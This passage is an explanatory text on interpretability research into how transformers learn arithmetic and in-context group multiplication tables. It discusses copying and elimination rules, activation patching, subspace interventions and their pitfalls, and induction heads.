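This conflict partly repeats the dispute over cosets. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be computing a wave of period 10 and responding only near its peak, and a neuron that responds to a range could do the same with a wave of period 100. The heuristics may therefore be the helix as it appears in individual neurons. The two accounts differ in substance over whether the neurons together carry out a procedure that treats all sums alike. If the models use a clock, its accuracy should depend little on which two numbers make up a given sum. If they use a collection of heuristics, errors should cluster where too few patterns overlap to single out one answer. Models that get a fifth of two-digit sums wrong make enough errors to test these predictions.

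In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the models' behaviour. They fine-tuned models including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, and first tested whether the models multiply using partial products, as people do on paper. Training on multiplication made the models better at identifying some partial products, but training on partial products did not make them better at multiplication. Deng and colleagues concluded that the models learn direct links between small sets of input digits and single digits of the answer. They call these sets subgroups, though not in the sense of group theory. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so it should be easy to learn. The first digit depends mostly on the leading digits, and the middle digits depend on nearly all of them. Consistent with this, the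 models became accurate on the first and last digits early in training and on the middle digits late.

These results count against the schoolbook method, but they are compatible with helices, since a circle of period 10 also links last digits to last digits. Calling the models "symbolic learners" also uses "symbolic" in a looser sense than the renaming test requires. A model that has learned that 7 times 8 ends in 6 has learned a fact about those particular digits, and would have to relearn it if the digits swapped meanings.

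## A task in which no token has a fixed meaning, and the rules that could solve it

Todd and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the tokens change meaning from one sequence to the next. The task extends the lettered clock to other finite groups.

### Making a sequence

A program writes each training sequence in three steps.

1. It picks one or more groups at random from a collection of eleven. These are the cyclic groups C₃ to C₁₀, which are clocks with three to ten positions, and the dihedral groups D₃, D₄ and D₅, which are the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the pentagon. The chosen groups may have at most 16 elements in total.
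2. It gives each element its own letter, at random, from an alphabet of 16. Two groups in the same sequence never share a letter.
3. It picks 200 true products at random from these groups, writes them as facts such as "kd=p", and joins them with commas.

Suppose the program picks C₄ and C₃. It might write the four positions of C₄ as k, d, p and m, and the three positions of C₃ as f, h and j. The sequence could then begin "dd=p, hj=f, pm=d", because two quarter turns make a half turn, a third of a turn plus two thirds makes a full turn, and a half turn plus three quarters of a turn ends at a quarter turn. The only clue to which group a fact belongs to is which letters occur together. In the next sequence, k might stand for a reflection of the pentagon.

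The network reads such a sequence of about 1,000 tokens and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The main network has four layers, eight attention heads per layer, and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. Training usually took between 30,000 and 75,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. Todd and colleagues report most results for this network, but found similar patterns in networks trained from other random starting points.

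### What random letters rule out

A letter is equally likely to stand for any element of the chosen groups, so knowing that a token is k gives no information about its meaning. If training adjusted the embedding of k to suit its meaning in one sequence, the change would do harm in the next, where k means something else. The embeddings can still distinguish the letters, but they can't store the letters' values. The one small exception is that Todd and colleagues never used one of the 16 letters for an identity element during training, so that they could later test the network on an assignment it had not seen. That letter's embedding could store this fact.

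The network can't memorize all the assignments either. There are 16 · 15 · … · 9, or about 519 million, ways to letter the eight elements of C₈. Some produce the same table, as the mirror swap did on the four-position clock, but about 130 million different tables remain for C₈ alone. In 75,000 steps, the network trains on fewer than 10 million sequences.

The network could still build a temporary geometry by working out an angle for each letter from the facts in the sequence and holding it in the residual stream of later layers. Large language models can do something similar. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk over the grid, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. With enough context,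 the model's internal vectors for the words formed a recognizable grid. Accuracy began to climb rapidly shortly after the vectors of neighbouring words had come closest together. A model that only copied neighbours it had already seen would have improved along a different curve.

Existing meanings can interfere with such a map. When Park and colleagues linked the days of the week in a scrambled order, the weekly circle remained dominant in the vectors, and the new ring appeared only in weaker directions. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated the scrambled order as a rule instead of showing examples, and the new order dominated. In the model Gemma-31B, distances between the vectors for the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with distances in the invented order and −0.03 with those in the real week. The vectors for arbitrary tokens formed a tree when the prompt described one.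 Replacing the activation for one item with that for another made the model name the second item's successor, so the model was using the map to answer.

Smaller models did this less reliably, and Llama-3.1-8B did not build such a map from a stated rule. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a related difficulty with the random-walk task, where models formed the map but struggled to use it.

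A four-layer network has few steps in which to build a temporary geometry, such as an arrangement of the letters around a clock. It could start with some letter g, look up gg, multiply the result by g again, and so on, but each lookup that depends on the previous one needs another layer of attention. This makes a temporary clock less likely but doesn't rule it out, because shortcuts such as repeated doubling reduce the number of lookups needed.

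### Accuracy and new groups

After 50 facts, the network can answer about 45% of queries by copying an earlier one, and after 200 facts, about 90%. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested the network on *held-out* sequences, in which neither "xy=" nor "yx=" appears before the query "xy=". Accuracy on these queries stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended close to 100%. The jump resembles the grokking of modular addition, where the network first memorized a fixed set of examples. Here, however, the program generates new sequences throughout training, so the network must have been slow to learn a method other than copying.

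Accuracy also rises with the number of facts in the context. Larger groups need more facts, as expected from the size of their tables (C₄ has 16 products and C₁₀ has 100). The network needed only a few facts to do well on C₄ and C₆, while D₅ took about 200 to reach near-perfect accuracy. For C₃, however, accuracy on held-out queries falls after 25 facts, possibly because long sequences that leave out one of its products almost never occur in training. C₃ has only nine products, and 199 random draws from them would miss a particular one less than once in ten billion sequences.

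The network also did well on groups that weren't in its training data. There are five groups with eight elements, and the training collection contains two of them, C₈ and D₄. Held-out accuracy on the other three was about as high as on C₈ and D₄. This rules out that the network merely memorized the eleven training tables, recognized which one a sequence came from, and filled in the missing product. The new tables differ considerably from the old ones. For example, the number of non-identity elements that are their own inverse is one in C₈ and five in D₄, but seven in C₂ × C₂ × C₂, one of the new groups. All three new groups are the same size as groups in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on larger groups.

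### Five rules and five test sets

We can tell from held-out accuracy that the network has some method besides copying, but not which one, because several rules often give the same answer. Suppose the context contains "dc=c" and "dp=p", and the query is "dp=". Copying gives p. The identity rule also gives p, because "dc=c" shows that d is the identity. One such fact is enough in a group, because if e is the identity, then dc = c = ec, and cancellation gives d = e. Removing "dp=p" isolates the identity rule, since there is then nothing to copy, but removing "dc=c" would not isolate copying, because "dp=p" also shows that d is the identity.

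Todd and colleagues wrote a test set for each of five rules, with the facts that the rule needs:

- **Verbatim copying.** The context contains the fact that the query asks for, such as "kd=p" for "kd=".
- **Commutative copying.** The context contains "dk=p" but not "kd=p".
- **Identity.** The query contains the identity element, and an earlier fact reveals which letter that is.
- **Cancellation.** The context contains the facts that share the query's left or right symbol, and their answers rule out every candidate but one.
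- **Associativity.** The context contains three facts that together yield the answer.

The last three sets contain nothing that either form of copying could use.

Associativity takes the most steps. If the context contains "gh=y", "xg=f" and "fh=z", then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z. In the table of C₄, for instance, the facts "ba=c", "bb=e" and "ea=a" are enough to answer the query "bc=", because bc = b(ba) = (bb)a = ea = a. Elimination alone can't answer it, because the two facts with b on the left rule out only c and e, leaving both a and b.

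The network's accuracy on the five sets, in percent, depends on the number of facts in the context:

| Test set | 5 facts | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Commutative copying | 92 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Identity | 94 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Cancellation | 57 | 94 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| Associativity | 65 | 66 | 60 | 57 | 40 |

The decline at the end of the cancellation row is odd, since extra facts shouldn't make elimination harder. It may result from how the sequences reach their length. In Todd and colleagues' printed example for this set, four of the nine facts are repeats. If the sequences of 200 facts also consist mostly of repeats, they look very different from ordinary training sequences.

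### How many queries the rules could answer

The test sets show how well the network performs when the right facts are present, but not how often those facts appear in ordinary sequences. To measure that, Todd and colleagues wrote a short program for each rule and ran it on 2,000 random training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. They call the percentage of sequences a rule can solve its *coverage*. The figures below are areas under the curve of coverage against the number of facts, so they average over short and long contexts, which is why the network itself scores 92.4 rather than nearly 100.

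| | Training sequences | Held-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9 | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1 | – |
| Identity | 4.2 | 28.7 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 39.1 |
| Associativity | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| All rules together | 90.4 | 84.7 |
| The network | 92.4 | 87.3 |

The programs ran in the order of the table, each on only the sequences that the earlier ones had left unsolved. The query "dp=" from the example above would count towards copying, although the identity rule also solves it. The 4.2 points for identity therefore cover only sequences that copying did not solve, and the identity rule could solve many more training sequences on its own. A different order would move points between rules without changing the total.

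The training figures are also less reliable because the program for commutative copying, as printed, checks only whether the reversed fact is present, not whether its answer is correct. In D₅, 60 of the 100 ordered pairs give a different product when reversed, so the program can count a query as solved by copying when copying would give the wrong answer. The held-out figures avoid this problem because those sequences contain no reversed facts.

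Coverage measures how many sequences a rule could solve, but the network may solve the same sequences in another way. The totals of 84.7 and 87.3 are close, but two solvers can have similar scores and fail on different sequences. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether the network fails on the sequences that the rules leave unsolved, or from finding the rules inside the network. Todd and colleagues traced the rules for copying, identity and cancellation to particular attention heads and subspaces inside the network.

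The network outperforms the rules mainly on held-out sequences with few facts. Guessing could explain some of this advantage. If elimination leaves two candidates, a network that picks one at random is right half the time, but the coverage program counts the sequence as unsolved.

### The weakness on associativity

Guessing also makes the associativity scores hard to interpret. Todd and colleagues take an accuracy of about 60% as a sign that the network has only partially learned the property. But in the example from C₄, elimination leaves a and b, so a network that hasn't learned associativity would be right half the time by guessing between them. It could do better by using "ea=a", which makes e the identity and so rules out b as the answer to "bc=", since that would make c the identity too. A fair baseline would be the network's accuracy on similar queries without the three helpful facts.

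Todd and colleagues also trained networks with two to ten layers, two to eight heads per layer and several widths. Those at least 512 numbers wide all scored between 93% and 100% on held-out queries, but their associativity scores ranged from 52% to 88%, with no clear relation to size. The network with eight layers had the lowest associativity score, yet its held-out accuracy of 99.4% matched the best of the group. A network can evidently do very well on this task without answering associativity queries reliably.

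This is hard to reconcile with the coverage figures. Identity and cancellation together cover 67.8% of the held-out sequences, and the network solves 87.3%, so it gets 19.5 points by other means. If it solved 60% of the sequences that only associativity covers, that would account for about 10 of those points. The other 9 or so would have to come from guessing or from an unidentified rule. This estimate is rough, because the associativity test may be harder than ordinary sequences. Still, the unexplained part of the network's performance is probably larger than the 2.6-point gap between the totals.

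The weak scores also count against a temporary geometry. A network that adds angles needs no separate mechanism for associativity, because addition is associative. Suppose it has found angles that fit the facts "gh=y", "xg=f" and "fh=z". If each letter stands for its angle, then x + y = x + g + h = f + h = z, so adding the angles of x and y gives the angle of z. Such a network might have trouble finding the angles, but once it had them, associativity queries should be no harder than others.

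Associativity also distinguishes groups from other Latin squares. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, attributes the simplicity of group tables to this law, since the Latin-square property alone allows many more tables. Four given letters can form 576 Latin squares, of which 16 are group tables. Eight letters can form about 10²⁰, of which 22,080 are group tables. A solver that made full use of associativity might therefore need very few facts. Huh poses the open problem of whether a method that favours associative tables can recover a group of n elements from a number of random entries proportional to n log n. For n = 10, the size of D₅, that number is about 23 times an unknown constant. The network needed 200 facts for D₅, twice the number of entries in the whole table, though many of them would be repeats.

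### Tables that are not groups

Todd and colleagues also tested the network on three kinds of structure that lack some properties of a group, none of which it had seen in training. On held-out queries it did well on semigroups, reached at most 50% on quasigroups, and scored close to zero on magmas. Of the three, only semigroups must be associative, only quasigroups must allow cancellation, and none needs an identity element, according to the online reference Groupprops.

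The failure on magmas is expected. If a table is filled at random, the missing product is independent of the others, so no method can infer it.

In quasigroups, elimination remains valid, and the network does much better on queries where elimination leaves a single answer. The identity rule, however, can go wrong, because "xz=z" proves that x is the identity in a group but not in a quasigroup. Such facts are still common in quasigroups, since every column of a Latin square contains its own heading exactly once. For example, in subtraction on the four-position clock, 0 − 2 = 2, so a solver using the rule would take 0 to be the identity and answer "0−1=" with 1, but the correct answer is 3. These mistakes may account for part of the low score. A *loop*, which is a quasigroup with an identity element, would provide a cleaner test of how much the network depends on associativity, because the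 identity rule works there as it does in a group.

The success on semigroups is much harder to explain. Semigroups are only guaranteed to be associative, and associativity is the property on which the network is weakest. Elimination can also give wrong answers. In multiplication on the numbers 0 to 3 with wraparound at 4, a solver using elimination that has seen "2·1=2" would rule out 2 as the answer to "2·3=", although 2 is correct. Todd and colleagues call the result surprisingly good but do not explain it. Perhaps the semigroups they used had helpful features that the definition does not require. The multiplication table above has an identity and is commutative, and 8 of its 16 products are 0, so always answering 0 would be right half the time. Testing the network on semigroups without an identity or a dominant answer would show whether it relies on such features.

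## How interventions test a proposed strategy, and how they can mislead

Test sets show which problems a network can solve, but different internal computations can give the same answers. To tell these computations apart, researchers read the network's activations, or change them and see how the answer changes. Reading activations shows what information is present at some point in the network, but finding out whether the network uses that information requires changing them.

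### Reading activations

An *attention pattern*, the weights that a head gives to earlier positions, is the easiest evidence to read. Suppose a head at the end of "kd=" puts 95% of its weight on the p in "dk=p". Commutative copying would produce this pattern, so it is a good reason to suspect that strategy. But the weights only show which positions the head reads from. The head could raise the logit of p, lower it, or write something that later layers don't use. One head in Todd and colleagues' network raises the logit of the answer it attends to when it copies, but lowers the logit of the identity element when it attends to facts that reveal which letter is the identity.

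*Direct logit attribution* multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to get the head's direct contribution to each logit, apart from a rescaling that most transformers apply first. If one head contributes 6 to the logit of p and everything else contributes −1, the logit is 5. An early head may contribute nothing directly to any letter's logit and still be essential, because a later head depends on its output to find the right fact.

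A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for the closure set, a researcher collects activations from many sequences, labels each by whether the letter m belongs to the query's group, trains the classifier, and measures its accuracy on new sequences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. A probe can read the gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron has no outgoing connections and so affects nothing. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from other information.

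*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for the task, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. The third suggests an experiment in which researchers set the state to a wrong value and check whether the network makes the corresponding mistake.

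### Steering and patching

*Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to an activation x, giving x + αv. The direction often comes from comparing two groups of inputs, such as queries with and without an identity element. If the answer changes as expected, the later layers respond to this direction. But the response depends on α, and a large α can produce an activation that no real input would cause.

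*Activation patching* instead overwrites activations in one run with activations stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, it receives the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in this context. Researchers usually repeat the experiment for many layers, positions and pairs of inputs.

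Todd and colleagues measure the result by the *indirect effect*:

IE = P(target | patched) − P(target | unpatched)

The target is the answer the patch should produce. Suppose one context contains "kd=p" and another contains nothing to copy. If the model gives p a probability of 0.06 in the second context, and patching in a head's output from the first raises it to 0.90, the indirect effect is the increase, 0.84. Averaging this over many pairs of contexts gives the head's *average indirect effect*.

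A large effect shows that the head's output can carry something that leads to the answer, but not whether that is the finished answer or an intermediate result. A small effect doesn't prove that the head is unimportant. If two heads each supply the answer, disabling one changes little, and if the answer depends on both, restoring one changes little. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much an experiment can miss in this way. A general cubic polynomial in two variables has ten terms, three of which (xy, x²y and xy²) contain both variables. If the output depends on two sites in the network through such a polynomial, and the connection between the sites is linear up to a constant, patching one site at a time cannot detect these three terms, which are 30% of the total. With five sites, the share rises to 71.4%.

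### Replacing part of an activation

A single activation can carry several pieces of information at once. A *subspace intervention* replaces only the part that lies along a few chosen directions:

W aₛ + (I − W) aₛ′

Here aₛ and aₛ′ are the activations of the same component in runs s and s′. The projection matrix W keeps the part of an activation along the chosen directions, and I − W keeps the rest. Run s′ then continues with the mixture. For a single unit vector v, the mixture is aₛ′ + (v·aₛ − v·aₛ′)v.

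Researchers rarely know the right directions in advance, so they find them by training. They first work out what the network should output in the patched run if the directions carry a certain variable. They then adjust W to make this output as probable as possible, without changing the network's weights. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as *distributed alignment search*. It amounts to rotating the activation, swapping some of its coordinates, and rotating it back. The original version requires a separate search for the number of directions, while the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number during training.

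These experiments are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a rule. To test whether a network implements the algorithm, we choose a variable and two inputs. We run the algorithm on one input, but give the variable the value it has for the other input, and make the corresponding replacement in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs always agree. The share of input pairs on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself show where the network represents a variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own part of the network.

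Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a task with four items. The network must decide whether the first two items are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether these two results agree. For AABC the results are "same" and "different", so the answer is no. Changing the second result to "same" should change the answer to yes. No groups of neurons in the trained network corresponded to the two results, but after rotating the activations, the researchers found directions that matched them perfectly. In a second task, on whether one word implies another, the learned directions also passed the test perfectly, but they could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A network that has only stored which symbols are present can therefore appear to have stored the relation between them.

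### A pair that calls for a third answer

Suppose we want to test whether a network answers by removing the cancellation set from the closure set. The two runs below end with the same query, "kd=", but their facts come from two different letterings of the four-position clock.

| | Run s | Run s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | kk=d, kp=m, pd=k | kk=d, kh=p, hd=k |
| Closure set | k, d, p, m | k, d, p, h |
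| Cancellation set | k, d, m | k, d, p |
| Answer | p | h |

We take the directions that supposedly hold the closure set and patch their values from s into s′. The patched run should combine the closure set k, d, p, m with the cancellation set k, d, p, which leaves m. Neither original run would give this answer, because the facts in s rule m out and m does not occur in s′.

If the directions instead carry the finished answer of s, the patched run should answer p. If they carry nothing that the network uses, it should still answer h. An experiment that only tests whether patching restores p, the correct answer of s, cannot distinguish a closure set from a finished answer. The network can produce m only by combining information from s and s′. Todd and colleagues used pairs of this kind to train one subspace for the closure set and another for the cancellation set.

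But the subspaces were trained to produce such answers, so success might come more from training W than from how the network ordinarily works.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the network returns x through the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output, while the second is *dormant* because its value is always zero, although it could affect the output if that value changed.

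We can patch a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit's value would give the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged. Instead, the difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit, which changes the output.

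They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Each test sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should complete it with the name that occurs only once. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order and measured how much this reduced the correct name's lead in logits over the other name. Patching a direction learned in the MLP of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the lead, but replacing the entire MLP activation increased the lead by 8%. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from the output. Without its disconnected part, the learned direction removed only 13.5% of the lead. A direction learned in the residual stream removed 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference. It still removed 127.5% without its disconnected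 part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is partly disconnected, because it overlaps with combinations of the second and third units that cancel in the output. When they patched only the connected part, without rescaling the shortened direction to length one, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one, so the check cannot separate them in this network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions.

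Wu, Geiger and colleagues also count the MLP direction as a failure because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. The correct name's lead in logits can shrink by half while its probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the change in this lead because several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half the lead matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for learning each direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction need only return the answer of the run it came from.

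The two sides largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. In Wu, Geiger and colleagues' own comparison, accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 4% in its MLP. The two sides disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates is an illusion or a discovery about the network. It may well be a discovery if the aim is to control the network, but it is misleading evidence about the strategy the network learned, because the network doesn't use the pathway when it solves the task.

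Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that an intervention can mislead if one direction distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction changes the output, even when neither is disconnected or dormant. They call the result a *parasite feature*. In the language model Pythia-1B, they trained an intervention that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that no competent model of English would use. The intervention also worked on sentences held out from training.

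Their second case is more worrying for tests like the one with m. Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, which requires carrying a one, and gets 91. After a patch from 18 + 11, which has no carry, it should answer 81, which is also an answer that neither run would give. A learned intervention produced such answers with high accuracy, but the two dimensions it had found turned out to be unnecessary for addition. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other components may have compensated. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations around within the two dimensions, they found that sums with and without a carry were separated, but both were in a region where the model's answer stayed the same. The answer changed only along a different direction. By contrast, when they tested a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject and its verb, singular and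 plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

These interventions used a slightly more flexible map than a rotation, and rotations alone worked less well. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

### Maps that do the computation themselves

A successful intervention is weaker evidence for a proposed algorithm when the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables is more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They mainly assume that different inputs always lead to different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activation, run the proposed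 algorithm itself, and choose a new activation that makes the network give the required answer.

The proof only shows that such a map exists, and a map that fits every training case could fail on new ones. But in experiments, nonlinear maps also did well on held-out data. On the task with the two names, they reached 100% accuracy in language models with random, untrained weights, and they also succeeded in small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model did.

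Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore useful, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. If they don't, the search may miss the proposed algorithm even when the network uses it. Researchers studying probes had earlier faced the same trade-off between power and accuracy, and never resolved it.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with strict limits on the map, more than one explanation may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched the small network exhaustively and found 85 subnetworks, or *circuits*, that compute XOR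 perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but more than one interpretation still remained.

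XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could predict different results. A task with millions of possible contexts can have many more such cases, but they help only if the experiments test them. In the dispute over cosets, interventions on a network that could not be using the proposed method still gave results in the predicted direction. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts and controls a network's behaviour. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but it cannot settle which of two strategies a network has learned if both predict the same results on every case tested.

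### Tests that a wrong explanation should fail

Researchers should at least train W on some pairs and test it on others, ideally with new combinations of letters and facts. This guards against directions that work only on their training pairs, but parasite features and nonlinear maps have passed such tests. They can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network, or with a rule that the trained network would not be expected to follow, such as producing the letter after the predicted answer in the alphabet. If W works as well with that rule as with the real one, it is so flexible that its success is only weak evidence that the network uses the real rule.

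The rule should also predict when an intervention will not produce a clear answer. In the pair above, patching the closure set in the opposite direction, from s′ into s, combines the closure set k, d, p, h with s's cancellation set k, d, m. This leaves p and h, so the network should split its probability between them. Patching the closure set between two runs that share the same one should change nothing, even if their answers differ. If the patched directions carried the finished answer instead, both predictions would fail.

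Comparisons across layers and components can expose a dormant pathway, as they did in GPT-2. Replacing the component's entire activation transfers both sets, so the patched run should answer p, just as s does. If replacing the entire activation has no effect but replacing a few directions within it does, those directions probably work through a pathway that the network normally leaves unused. It would also be surprising if a single direction could hold a closure set drawn from 16 letters, since the set involves 16 separate yes-or-no facts. Removing the directions should reduce performance much more on queries that require elimination than on queries the network can answer by copying.

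Testing a model on new algebraic structures can distinguish rules that give the same answers on familiar ones. Elimination is valid for every Latin square, so if the model uses it, the same directions should work on unseen groups and on quasigroups whenever only one candidate remains.

The most convincing support comes from methods that do not share the same weakness. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the order of the names in GPT-2 without training on the model's answers. They calculated which change to the residual stream would most shift the attention of later heads from one name to the other. This direction changed the answer in 45.1% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the learned one. A similar check for elimination is to find the heads that write into the cancellation directions. At the end of "kd=", these heads should attend to facts with k on the left or d on the right,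 and direct logit attribution should show that they demote the answers of those facts.

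## Answering by matching earlier statements

Copying the answer from an identical or reversed fact is enough to solve about 80% of Todd and colleagues' training sequences. Attention heads do this kind of lookup, and the simplest ones match a single token.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two layers of attention learn to continue repeated sequences. In the sequence "h m d k h", for example, m followed the earlier h, so m is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers work together to produce this guess.

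1. A *previous-token head* in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. The position of m then holds both its own token, m, and its predecessor, h.
2. An *induction head* in the later layer acts at the last position, where the current token is h. It looks for a position whose stored predecessor is h, and finds the one that holds m.
3. The induction head copies that position's own token, which raises the logit of m.

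In the induction head, W_Q reads the current token and W_K reads the stored predecessor at each earlier position, so the attention score is high when the two match. W_V and W_O then copy the token at the attended position to the current one. The circuit needs two layers because a position holds no information about the preceding token until a head in an earlier layer copies it there. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially wider to do the same.

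*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. At each token in the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of common phrases does not help. The rule works for any tokens, so an ideal induction head passes the renaming test.

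### Matching two symbols at once

A head that matches only one token helps little in the algebra task. At the end of "kd=", the current token is "=", which occurs in every fact. The right answer is the token that followed k, d and "=", so each position needs a record of several tokens before it.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, observed how a trained network builds such a record. Their transformer had eight layers with one head each and learned to continue strings from randomly generated artificial languages. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. After layer 2, each position stored the token before it. The layer 3 head could then copy both the previous token and the token stored with it, so each position held the two tokens before it. The layer 5 head used this record to match pairs, so in a string of the form "ABC…AB", it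 attended to C.

The record must also preserve the order of the tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers with one head each can match any fixed number of tokens in order. The proof uses a weighted sum in which each step back triples a token's weight. If we leave out the "=", "kd" becomes 3k + d and "dk" becomes 3d + k, where k and d are orthogonal unit vectors. The head compares two sums by the cosine of the angle between them. The table shows how closely four earlier pairs match the query "kd" under this scheme and two others with more similar weights.

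| Earlier pair | Weights 3 and 1 | Weights 3 and 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dk | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| kh | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| hd | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

With weights 3 and 1, the head finds exact matches, but it ranks "kh" above "dk", the reverse of "kd". With equal weights, it scores "kd" and "dk" the same. With weights 3 and 2, it ranks the exact pair first, the reversed pair close behind, and pairs that share only one letter well below, which is the order a copying head needs in a commutative group.

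Small differences in similarity can produce large differences in attention, because softmax is exponential. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can multiply a position's weight by a fixed factor for every matching token, and reports finding the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers. If the factor is 20, a position with one matching token gets 20 times the weight of a position with none, and a position with two gets 400 times the weight. An exact match therefore usually determines the answer, and partial matches determine it when there is no exact match.

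### The copying head in the algebra network

To find the heads responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues took each head's output at the final "=" in sequences that contained the queried fact and patched it into random sequences with nothing to copy. Head 6 in layer 3 (head 3.6) had an average indirect effect of 0.91 on the probability of the copied answer over 200 sequences. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 3 is the last of the four.) No other head had an effect above 0.08. Head 3.6 also stood out when the source sequences contained only the reversed fact, with an average effect of 0.48.

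The head's attention depends on which facts the context contains. For the query "kd=", its behaviour is as follows:

| Facts in the context | Where head 3.6 attends | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| kd=p and dk=p | the answer of "kd=p" | p |
| dk=p only | the "=" and the answer of "dk=p" | p |
| neither | often its own position | no letter strongly |
| kd=p and a false kd=m | both answers | p and m |

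The first two rows show that exact facts take precedence over reversed ones. A record with slightly unequal weights would explain this. Suppose the weights are 3 and 2, and the head multiplies the similarities by 50 before applying softmax. The exact fact then gets about 47 times the attention of the reversed one. If the exact fact is missing, the reversed fact gets about 100,000 times the attention of a fact that begins with "kh". This is only a possible mechanism, since Todd and colleagues did not trace how earlier layers record the two symbols for head 3.6.

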